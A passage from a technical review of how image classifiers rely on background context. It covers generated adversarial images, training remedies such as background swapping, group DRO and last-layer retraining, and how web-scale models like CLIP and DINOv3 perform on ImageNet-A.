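Most of these photographs aren't natural adversarial images in the strict sense, because an empty feeder doesn't belong to any of the 1,000 classes, so no label is correct. Some pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues found do qualify. They show bees on a feeder, which the networks labeled "hummingbird" although "bee" is a class. Many photographs of fountains have the same problem. Water jets appear more often in the training photographs of fireboats, so a fountain with a jet may be labeled "fireboat". *Towards Fast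 and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the water jet as a known shortcut in an experiment on telling fireboats from lifeboats.

### Generating new images

A third way is to generate the images with a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears, usually guided by a text description. It can show an object in a setting where few people would photograph it, for example a bench in a swimming pool.

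#### ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of objects from 113 classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. They kept only the pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP all misclassified. After people checked the labels, 4,835 pictures remained, of which 3,764 varied the background. The table shows accuracy on those pictures for three models that weren't used in the selection.

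| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-D, backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.7% | 12.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7% | 7.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 20.6% |

The selection accounts for most of this drop. Before it, the largest CLIP model got 95.8% of the pictures with varied backgrounds right, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet, so the generated pictures were easier than ordinary photographs even though many of the combinations were strange. At a 4.2% error rate, finding one failure takes about 24 pictures (1/0.042), before anyone discards the badly drawn ones. As with ImageNet-A, the low scores show that failures transfer to other models, but they are weak evidence of how often an unusual background causes a failure.

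#### Steering the generator

Other methods push the generator toward pictures that a classifier gets wrong. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, do this by adjusting how Stable Diffusion represents a single word. The generator turns each word of the description into a list of numbers, its embedding. For the description "a high-quality image of a cat", they keep everything fixed except the embedding $\hat e$ of "cat", which they change to minimize

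$$L\big(F(G(z;\hat e)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,R(\hat e, e).$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $z$ is its random starting point, $F$ is the classifier and $y$ is the intended wrong label. The second term penalizes moving far from the original embedding $e$, so that the picture still shows a cat.

The 200 attempts, 20 for each of ten classes, all started from a picture that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. In 43.5% of them, at least one of the pictures produced along the way fooled the ResNet-50 while still showing the intended object. Changing the random starting point instead worked only 10% of the time. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so an outsider can't use it. The successful pictures also differ in color, viewing angle and style, not only in background.

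In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) build on the idea of contextual shortcuts. They guide a diffusion model partly toward the true class and partly toward a description that names both the true class and a wrong one. The resulting image tends to include elements of the wrong class, which they expect classifiers to treat as evidence for that class. They also use one classifier's gradients, but their aim is to fool other classifiers.

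The pictures made using gradients from a ResNet-50 fooled eight other classifiers between 45% and 72% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations made against the same ResNet-50 fooled those eight 4% to 12% of the time, hardly more often than the unperturbed photographs did. This fits the idea that visible context transfers better than faint pixel patterns.

But part of the 45% to 72% may have nothing to do with context. Collins and colleagues also tested an older method that only adds a classifier's gradient to the generation process. They observe that its pictures hardly differ from those made without the gradient, yet the older method's pictures fooled the other eight classifiers 30% to 44% of the time. This is probably because many generated pictures are poor or ambiguous examples of their class to begin with.

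#### Editing without access to the model

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes the most recent of these methods, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), which needs only the classifier's output. A language model proposes changes to a photograph's background, its weather or the surface of its object, and an image editor makes them. The program then uses the classifier's confidence scores to choose which changes to develop further or combine. It can query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph.

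On 1,000 photographs, ASA fooled a ResNet-50 94.1% of the time, and the successful attempts took 9.1 queries on average. It fooled MambaVision, the most resistant of the eight classifiers, 77.9% of the time. Pictures made to fool one vision transformer also fooled ten other models between 37% and 62% of the time.

Song and colleagues then reused the successful instructions, unchanged, on new photographs of the same classes. A ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of 21,500 photographs edited with instructions found on the vision transformer. This suggests that a certain kind of scene can make a class persistently prone to misclassification, so an attacker would have to find that kind of scene only once.

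However, the 49.5% includes photographs that the network would have gotten wrong without any editing. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about a quarter of ImageNet's test photographs. Instructions written without the guided search led to errors on 33.4%, so the search added about 16 percentage points. The results also combine changes to the background with changes to weather and surfaces, so we can't tell from them how much the background contributed.

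### Are generated images natural?

Generated and edited images aren't natural adversarial images by the definition used here, but some researchers use the term for any adversarial image that looks realistic. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, describe generating an unlimited number of natural adversarial examples. *VENOM* (2025) presents a method meant to make adversarial images look natural by keeping them close to the distribution of natural images.

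The distinction matters because an artifact from the generator, rather than the scene, might cause a classifier to fail. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) notes that image generators can still produce artifacts. Collins and colleagues suspect that visible artifacts inflated the success rate against a large vision transformer in one of their experiments.

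They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is closer, to measure how closely their pictures resemble the natural adversarial images in ImageNet-A. With a ResNet-50 supplying the gradients, pictures aimed at a random wrong class scored 77.3. Pictures aimed at a similar class fooled more classifiers but resembled ImageNet-A less, scoring 95.9, about the same as the 94.7 for ordinary photographs.

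#### Checking the label

A generated picture doesn't show a real object, so people need to confirm that it looks like what it was meant to show. The studies differ a great deal in how they check this.

ImageNet-D has the most thorough check. Graduate students reviewed the pictures first, and then 679 online workers completed 1,540 labeling tasks, with hidden test questions to catch careless answers. Their agreement was 91.09%. The rule was lenient, though, because workers could accept a picture if they recognized the object or if it could serve the same function as the intended one. Someone might accept an odd-looking bowl as a "mixing bowl" even if they wouldn't have called it that themselves.

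In SD-NAE, the researchers judged the pictures themselves and used only ten classes that were easy to recognize. This check matters more the longer the search runs. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* reports that SD-NAE's pictures gradually drift away from their original class as the optimization continues, so after enough steps the classifier may be right to change its answer.

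ASA uses the same AI model to propose edits and to check that the main object is still there and the edit looks plausible, so the check may miss problems that the model also missed when proposing the edit. As one safeguard, Song and colleagues don't count a success if the classifier names an object mentioned in the instructions.

NatADiff's success rate is the share of its pictures that a classifier doesn't assign to the intended class. That is a weak test for a method that deliberately mixes two classes. One of its examples is a burger with "banana" as the wrong class. If a picture like that also shows a recognizable banana, "banana" may be a reasonable answer. Without human judgments, readers can't tell how many of the successes are real mistakes by the classifier.

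### Has anyone done this to a deployed classifier?

These studies don't document anyone deliberately using context to fool a deployed classifier, but they weren't designed to find such a case, so this isn't evidence that it hasn't happened. Their results come from research models. Lin and colleagues describe work like theirs as being about naturally occurring errors, whereas research on pixel perturbations usually assumes an attacker.

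The closest case mentioned so far is the phone app "Not Hotdog", which people fooled on purpose, but nothing indicates that the background was responsible. The failures in the camera-trap and chest X-ray studies did involve context, but nobody was trying to cause them.

A method that fools a research model also may not fool a product. ASA relies on confidence scores to tell which edits are helping, so it would have much less information from a service that returns only a label. A photograph chosen in advance for its context doesn't need that feedback, but it works only if the product's training data contained the same association.

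## What reduces reliance on background, and at what cost?

Training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds can almost eliminate its reliance on background, but it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Other methods change the training objective, the network's last layer, its explanations, or how it processes an image during testing. Several of these need labels that most datasets lack, and few of the methods aimed at background have been tested on ImageNet-A.

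### Changing the training pictures

If the background predicts the label in the training pictures, the most direct remedy is to break that link. Xiao and colleagues did this by training a ResNet-50 on pictures from their nine-class dataset with random backgrounds. They trained other networks on the unedited photographs and on pictures with backgrounds from the same class.

| Test pictures | Trained on unedited photographs | Trained on own-class backgrounds | Trained on random backgrounds |
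|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Pasted, own-class background | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Pasted, random background | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background only (tiled) | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

The background gap fell from 20 points to about zero. On random backgrounds, the new network gained 18 points by these figures (17.3 in the paper's text).

The network trained on randomized backgrounds lost 12.7 points of accuracy on unedited photographs. The network trained with backgrounds from each object's own class lost 10.9, so randomizing the backgrounds accounts for only 1.8 points of the loss. The rest probably comes from training on rough cutouts and never seeing an unedited photograph. Adding some unedited photographs to the training set might recover much of the loss, but it would also restore part of the link between background and label.

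The training backgrounds have to be random, not merely different from the object's usual ones. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects that always had a background from the next class on the list. It scored 78.1% on new images made the same way but only 48.5% on objects with backgrounds from their own class. It had learned to link each class with its new backgrounds instead of ignoring the background.

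#### Automated background swapping

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, describe a way to produce such pictures with little manual work:

1. People take a few hundred training photographs and mark which squares of a 16 by 16 grid contain the object. A second network learns from these examples and marks the object in all the other photographs.
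2. An inpainting network fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
3. During training, a program resizes, moves and rotates each object at random and pastes it onto a background taken from a randomly chosen class.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, whose training set has four groups of very different sizes:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
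| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures. A classifier could therefore score 95% on similar pictures by using only the background, while misclassifying every waterbird on land. So researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

Background swapping raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 74.9% to more than 92.7%, and its average accuracy from 93.6% to 95.0%. In a harder version of the test, Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 birds with mismatched backgrounds from the training set. Worst-group accuracy was only 33.4% with ordinary training but 92.2% with background swapping, which creates new images of birds on mismatched backgrounds.

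These gains came with no loss of average accuracy. But every picture in Waterbirds is already a bird pasted onto a background, so we can't infer from this result whether swapping would lower accuracy on real photographs, as it did for Xiao and colleagues.

The filling doesn't need to be realistic. Using the picture's average color instead of the inpainting network's output lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points. Marking too small an area as the bird did much more harm, probably because the bird's edges then stayed in the background and ended up behind birds of the other kind.

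Generic augmentation with a combination of Mixup, CutMix and random color changes lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9% in the harder version. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that these augmentations strengthen the bias toward background. Yet CutMix alone raised a ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies less on background.

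#### Hiding whatever the network relies on

Another approach is to weaken the part of the picture the network depends on most, whether or not it belongs to the background. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, use the example of a goose that a network might confuse with a coot. Their program divides the picture into regions and adds them to a mask one at a time, each time choosing the region whose removal most favors "coot" over "goose". It then fills the masked regions with a mixture of blurred detail and average color, and keeps the edited picture only if the network still answers "goose" but by a smaller margin. The network trains on the original and edited pictures with the same label, so it has to learn to use the remaining evidence.

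This raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 79.0% to 81.5% on ImageNet and from 37.1% to 40.8% on ImageNet-R, the collection of artistic renditions. A ResNet-101 gained 1.6 points on ImageNet-R and lost 0.1 points on ImageNet. Training took 54% longer.

These results provide little evidence about reliance on background. The program may hide the goose's head rather than the background, and neither of the paper's two main tests of distribution shift, renditions and sketches, isolates a change of background.

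### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, to which the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), minimizes the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

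where $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in group $g$.

Suppose one network relies on the background and has an average loss of 0.1 on birds with matching backgrounds and 3 on the others. A second network relies on the bird and has a loss of 0.3 in every group. Ordinary training minimizes average loss. On the Waterbirds training set, where 95% of birds have matching backgrounds, the first network's average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 3 ≈ 0.25, so it does better than the second by this measure. Group DRO instead minimizes the loss in the worst group, which is 3 for the first network and 0.3 for the second, so it favors the second.

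The algorithm gives each group a weight. After each step it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and the losses stay at 3 and 0.1, the weights of the mismatched groups grow by a factor of about 18 relative to the others in 100 steps. Training then puts much more emphasis on classifying those birds correctly.

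One weakness is that a large network can memorize the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. Its training loss on them then falls to nearly zero, and the objective no longer pushes it to learn anything general about such pictures. Limiting memorization, for example by penalizing large weights or stopping training early, therefore matters a great deal.

In Roder and Schweighofer's comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2% and average accuracy from 93.6% to 94.8%. They decided when to stop training based on average accuracy on held-out images. This may have put group DRO at a disadvantage, since the network with the highest average accuracy doesn't always have the highest worst-group accuracy.

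#### Where do the group labels come from?

Group DRO requires a background label as well as a class label for every training picture. Waterbirds has both because its backgrounds were chosen when the dataset was built, but ImageNet has no background labels. Even if it did, sorting its 1.3 million photographs by 1,000 classes and 100 kinds of background would leave an average of 13 photographs per group, and many groups would be empty.

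Some methods try to guess the groups. Just Train Twice trains one network normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. If the first network relies on the background, those pictures are mostly birds in unusual places. They will also include any mislabeled pictures, which then get extra weight too.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that group DRO, Just Train Twice and similar methods need group labels, either for training or to choose settings during validation. It also cites a proof that no method can identify shortcuts in general without extra information. Two different processes can produce identical training pictures even if the background stays a reliable cue in only one of them. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone which process produced them, so someone has to supply extra information, such as that a cow on a beach is still a cow.

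### Retraining only the last layer

A network may already have learned to recognize the object but give the background too much weight. If so, the whole network doesn't need retraining. *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), first trains a network in the ordinary way. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.

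With balanced groups, the background no longer predicts the label, so relying on it doesn't help the classifier fit the training labels. The balanced set can be small because the last layer has far fewer weights than the whole network.

Roder and Schweighofer's results show how well the method works and what it depends on. The last two columns are for the harder version, which has no mismatched birds in training.

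| Method | Worst group | Average | Worst group, harder version | Average, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last layer, balanced groups (DFR) | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Last layer, groups unknown (AFR) | 78.6% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

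Without birds on mismatched backgrounds, only two groups remain, and the background separates them perfectly. Balancing these groups doesn't weaken the link between background and label, and group DRO's focus on the worst group doesn't favor using the bird over the background. AFR retrains the last layer without group labels by giving more weight to images on which the original network had a high loss. In the easier version, it scored 12 points lower than DFR on the worst group, which gives a rough idea of how much group labels help.

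#### Had the network already learned the object?

A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if DFR gets 90.7% of the worst group right, the frozen features must already have contained enough information to tell most waterbirds from landbirds. This is encouraging, because a network can then make background errors even when its features contain information about the object. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, networks did not use the more complex features.

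However, the ResNet-50 in this comparison started from pretrained weights. If these came from ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes, the network may have learned about birds before it was trained on Waterbirds. The result would then be weaker evidence of what a network learns from ordinary training on a biased dataset.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical images, where such a head start is less likely. It found that DFR could improve worst-group accuracy but left the models susceptible to spurious correlations.

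A correction at the end of a network may also come too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of pictures that differed only in whether a particular cue, such as the background, was present. At one layer at a time, they took the internal values at the cue's location and replaced them with the values from the picture without it. They measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

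$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x')}.$$

Here $z(x)$ is the score of the predicted class with the cue, $z(x')$ is the score without it, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If the scores are 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, $W_l$ is 0.75.

In later layers, $W_l$ eventually dropped, because information about the cue had spread to other parts of the picture. Wang and Lu conclude that a fixed correction at a late stage may change the answer without removing the accumulated dependence on the cue. This objection to DFR is weaker than it may seem, because DFR reweights features from the whole picture, not just those at the cue's original location. But if a single feature responds to both feathers and water, reweighting the last layer cannot separate the two.

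### Can removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Unlike the Waterbirds dataset, which has one known shortcut, real photographs have many. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported in "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

The cows and camels example shows how this can happen even to the best possible classifier. Suppose, as before, that the background is right 95% of the time and the animal's shape 90%. A third cue, an object that often appears nearby, such as a fence or a palm tree, is right 92% of the time. If the three are independent given the class, the best rule picks the answer that at least two of them support. Randomizing the backgrounds in training leaves the shape and the nearby object as the only useful cues. When they disagree, the best rule follows the nearby object because it is slightly more reliable.

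| Test pictures | Before randomizing backgrounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Like the original training set | 98.4% | 92.0% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| Nearby objects swapped | 85.5% | 0.0% |

A researcher who tested only for reliance on background would see a clear improvement. The remedy has also made the classifier fail completely when the nearby object is misleading. (If the shape were more reliable than the nearby object, the classifier would have switched to the shape, so a remedy for one shortcut works best when the network can recognize the object well.)

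Replacing the entire scene avoids this problem because it removes the fence along with the field. It can't remove misleading cues on the object itself, such as its color. Group DRO covers only the cues that define its groups, and the number of groups grows quickly as cues are added. Two classes and ten two-valued cues make 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups.

One shortcut doesn't always replace another. *MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing several shortcuts at once in transformers, suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, and says that the effects of such interactions are still unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, not that it uses meaningful features. The survey also notes that researchers rarely compare similar methods, partly because they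 use different names and assumptions.

### Training the explanation

If a heatmap shows that a network bases its answer on the background, one idea is to penalize it for that during training. Someone first marks the object in each training picture. The training program then computes how much each pixel contributed to the answer and adds a penalty for contributions from outside the object:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{i} (1 - m_i)\, |e_i|.$$

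Here $e_i$ is the contribution of pixel $i$, $m_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The contribution is often the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel.

A network can reduce this penalty while still relying on the background. Suppose its score for "cow" depends on how green the scene is, but only through a sharp jump at a greenness of 0.5. The score is flat around 0.1 and 0.9, so the gradient there is zero and there is no penalty. But changing the greenness from 0.9 to 0.1 could still change the network's prediction.

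Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether networks with better-looking explanations also behave better. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. The cue was the kind of background, a colored square in the corner, or a tint over the whole picture. They tested the networks on pictures in which the cue was random.

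They compared penalties on the explanation with methods that use the same object masks to change the training pictures, for example by also showing the network the object alone:

| | Largest average gain in explanation on the object | Largest average gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizing the explanation | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Changing the training pictures | smaller | 4.8 points |

So the penalty mostly made the explanations look better. Even the small accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ that gave the highest accuracy on the same random-cue test.

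The networks were also tested on the object alone and on the cue alone to check what they relied on. Training on the object alone was the most reliable way to shift networks toward the object, especially when the cue was a corner square or a strongly predictive background. It helped less with the color cast, which also covers the object and so can't be masked out. Many networks that improved on pictures with random cues got worse on pictures where the cue still predicted the class, as expected if they had stopped using it.

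The experiment used small synthetic pictures, so it doesn't rule out larger benefits on real photographs. Taesiri and colleagues cite a score of 24.1% on ImageNet-A for a vision transformer that Chefer and colleagues trained to base its answers more on the object. But zooming in at test time brought a ViT-B/32 to 24.7% without retraining.

### Zooming and averaging at test time

Changing how a trained network looks at a picture requires no new labels. In the simplest method, the network classifies several crops of the picture and averages the probabilities:

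$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x_k).$$

If a small animal is near the middle of a photograph, it fills more of the frame in some zoomed-in crops, leaving less background. Taesiri and colleagues found that combining predictions from such crops raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Keeping only the most confident crop did not raise accuracy on the ordinary photographs. However, combining predictions lowered accuracy on artistic renditions and sketches. A drawing may have little fine detail to zoom in on, and a close crop can cut off the outline that identifies the object.

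They also tested a more elaborate method called MEMO, which adjusts the network separately for each test picture. It makes 16 altered versions of the picture, averages the network's predictions, and changes the network's weights to reduce the entropy of that average,

$$H = -\sum_{y} \bar p(y) \log \bar p(y).$$

If the network labels half the versions "lynx" with certainty and the other half "park bench" with certainty, $H$ is about 0.69. If it labels all 16 "lynx" with certainty, $H$ is zero. The adjustment therefore pushes the network toward one confident answer for all the versions, and the adjusted network then classifies the original picture.

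The original MEMO alters the picture with a mixture of rotations, color changes and other edits. Taesiri and colleagues used only random zoomed-in crops instead. They compared the two on ImageNet-A with three ResNet-50s trained in different ways:

| ResNet-50 training | No adjustment | MEMO, mixed edits | MEMO, zoomed-in crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.9% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
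| MoEx and CutMix | 8.0% | 11.2% | 13.6% |

The gain in the first row means little, because simply retraining that network would produce a larger one. The gain in the last row is more substantial, but it removes only about 6% of that network's errors. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, zoomed-in crops with MEMO raised the accuracy of all three networks by 0.5 to 1.4 points.

Averaging over 16 crops takes about 16 times as much computation as classifying one, and MEMO also has to update the network for every picture. The crops can also agree on a wrong answer. If most of them show the bridge under a lynx, the update may only make the network more certain of "park bench".

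### Which remedies have been tested on ImageNet-A?

Most of the remedies with scores on ImageNet-A don't specifically target a learned link between background and label. These include zooming, MEMO, finding the object with a detector first, general augmentation such as CutMix, and training on small perturbations. The training that Chefer and colleagues used does target that link, but its score of 24.1% doesn't show how much it helped without a score for the same network beforehand.

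By contrast, the main evidence for randomized backgrounds, background swapping, group DRO and last-layer retraining comes from constructed datasets such as ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, or from specialist collections such as medical images. The explanation penalties compared by Dembinsky and colleagues were tested only on constructed pictures, and so was re-ranking a vision transformer's top two answers by the position of their patches. Chen and colleagues used real collections, but not ImageNet-A.

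Success on Waterbirds may not carry over to ImageNet-A. Waterbirds has two classes and two kinds of background, and the background causes most of the errors. On ImageNet-A, by the rough estimate given earlier, background directly accounts for only about a fifth of the errors of networks like ResNeXt-50. Removing all of those errors would raise ResNeXt-50's accuracy from 4.8% to between 21% and 25%. A network that couldn't use the background during training might do better, because it would have had to learn more about the objects.

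## Do models trained on web-scale data still fail this way?

Models trained on web-scale data now label most of ImageNet-A correctly, but many still lose accuracy when an object appears against an unusual background. In 2025 the best model scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A, about the same as the graduate students who helped build it. That score is weaker evidence about backgrounds than it may seem, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that networks trained on ImageNet-1K had misclassified, and models trained on other images may have learned different shortcuts.

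### How high are the scores?

The ResNeXt that had first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures scored 61.0% in 2019. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, did better without using ImageNet's labels. It has one network $f$ for images and another, $g$, for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training moves the embedding of each picture toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph $x$, researchers write a description $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and pick the class whose embedding points in the most similar direction:

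$$\hat y = \operatorname*{argmax}_k \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big).$$

This is zero-shot classification. With it, Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.3% on ImageNet-A for the version called CLIP ViT-L/14.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to compare newer models. They froze each trained network, trained one new linear layer on ImageNet-1K to turn the network's features into class scores, and tested the result on several image collections.

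| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Images with captions | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| ViT-22B | Labeled images | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | Images with captions | 87.9% | 81.6% |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 85.9% | 71.6% |

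The ViT-22B figures come from an earlier paper with a slightly different protocol. CLIP's 71.3% isn't comparable with any of these scores, because CLIP had no layer trained on ImageNet and used 224-pixel inputs. The probes of the models that learned from captions or from images alone used 448- or 512-pixel inputs.

Training a new layer on ImageNet doesn't necessarily help a model classify unusual photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after researchers added a linear layer trained on ImageNet. The new layer can learn ImageNet's links between backgrounds and labels even if the frozen network underneath did not rely on them.

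ImageNet-A is now too easy to separate the best models reliably. Perception Encoder gets about 825 of the 7,500 photographs wrong. Li and colleagues' volunteers rejected 127 of them as unusable, so bad labels could account for up to 15% of Perception Encoder's errors.

### Why did the scores rise?

Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs explains some of the differences in the table, since a small gain there often comes with a much larger gain on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder scores 3.4 points higher than Web-DINO on ImageNet and 17.4 points higher on ImageNet-A.

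Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't explain CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A over networks trained on ImageNet. In tests by Taesiri and colleagues, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 75.0% on ImageNet and 71.3% on ImageNet-A, while an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 scored 75.8% and 9.6%.

Part of this contrast may come from the names of the classes. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP has trouble with ambiguous names such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Ambiguous names probably lower CLIP's accuracy more on ImageNet's 1,000 classes than on ImageNet-A's 200, which Hendrycks and colleagues chose to be hard to confuse. This effect seems unlikely to account for a difference of 60 points.

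#### Captions

Captions aren't necessary for a high score. DINOv3 learned from images alone and scored 86.9%, more than SigLIP 2 or EVA-CLIP. (It did need ImageNet's labels for its final layer, and Siméoni and colleagues had mixed ImageNet photographs, without their labels, into its training data.)

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that captions remove shortcuts. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analyzed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders $W_I$ for images and $W_T$ for text. If the encoders are large enough, their simplified loss has an exact minimum:

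$$W_I^\top W_T = \frac{1}{\rho}\,\operatorname{Cov}(x_I, x_T),$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights and the covariance measures how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature. The model therefore gives weight to anything in the picture that tends to appear with a word, including the background.

Suppose the object feature is 1 for every camel and −1 for every cow, and the background feature is 1.2 for sand and −1.2 for pasture. If the background matches the animal 95% of the time, the covariances with the word "camel" are 1 for the object and 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 for the background. A camel on pasture then scores 1 − 1.08 × 1.2 ≈ −0.3 for "camel", up to a positive constant, so the model classifies it as a cow. If the background feature were only as strong as the object feature, the score would be 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the model would classify the camel correctly.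 In their theorem, Wang and colleagues also assume that the background is prominent and closely tied to the label.

They also tested this with real networks. They made pictures of nine classes, in which 80% of the pictures in each class had a background color specific to that class, and fine-tuned CLIP on them with captions that named either the object alone or the object and the color. When the test pictures had other background colors, neither kind of caption made CLIP notably more robust than ordinary training on labels. The experiment only covers fine-tuning, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from captions during the original training.

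#### Data, size and resolution

The training data is the best-supported explanation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues whose title attributes CLIP's robustness to its data. Later results for Web-DINO and DINOv3 fit this explanation. Both models have 7 billion parameters and learned from images alone, but DINOv3 scored 15.3 points higher on ImageNet-A. Siméoni and colleagues curated DINOv3's training images, whereas Web-DINO learned from uncurated ones. The training methods also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the data.

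Among models trained the same way, larger ones tend to do better. Three vision transformers trained on 3 to 4 billion labeled images scored 78.8%, 81.6% and 83.8%, in order of increasing size. But size doesn't make up for other differences. EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, scored 7.4 points lower than Perception Encoder, which has about 2 billion.

Higher resolution seems to matter less, at least for older networks. When Li and colleagues retrained four networks on larger inputs, the networks' scores on ImageNet-A rose by 1.1 to 3.9 points. ResNet-50 gained the most, but it had started at zero because of how the dataset was built. A network that recognizes objects better might gain more from extra detail on small objects.

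#### Overlap with the test photographs

Web-scale training sets may also contain some of the test photographs. Li and colleagues warned of this in 2021, because ImageNet-A's pictures came from public websites. Wang and colleagues cite later work that found that CLIP's training data contained earlier distribution-shift tests.

The presence of a test photograph in the training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score, since its caption may not have named the object. To measure the effect, researchers have to remove the matching pictures and retrain the model.

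### Does a high score mean that the shortcut is gone?

A model can score well on ImageNet-A and still rely on background. By the rough estimate given earlier, background directly caused about a fifth of the errors of ResNets and similar networks. A model that misclassified only those photographs would still score about 80%.

The filter is also a problem because it keeps only photographs that ResNet-50 mislabels. These can include photographs that exploit links ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet, such as the one between feeders and hummingbirds. But if CLIP learned a link from web pictures that ResNet-50 didn't learn from ImageNet, ResNet-50 will often label the relevant photographs correctly, and the filter will delete them.

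Tests that vary the background show that CLIP still depends on it. As mentioned earlier, Bersch and colleagues found that CLIP, like the other models they tested, became less accurate as the background became less related to the object. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
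| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

CLIP had not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned this dependence from its own training data.

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes another test, in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. It correctly identified only about 42% of the spiders on beaches, while random guessing would get 50%.

### CounterAnimal

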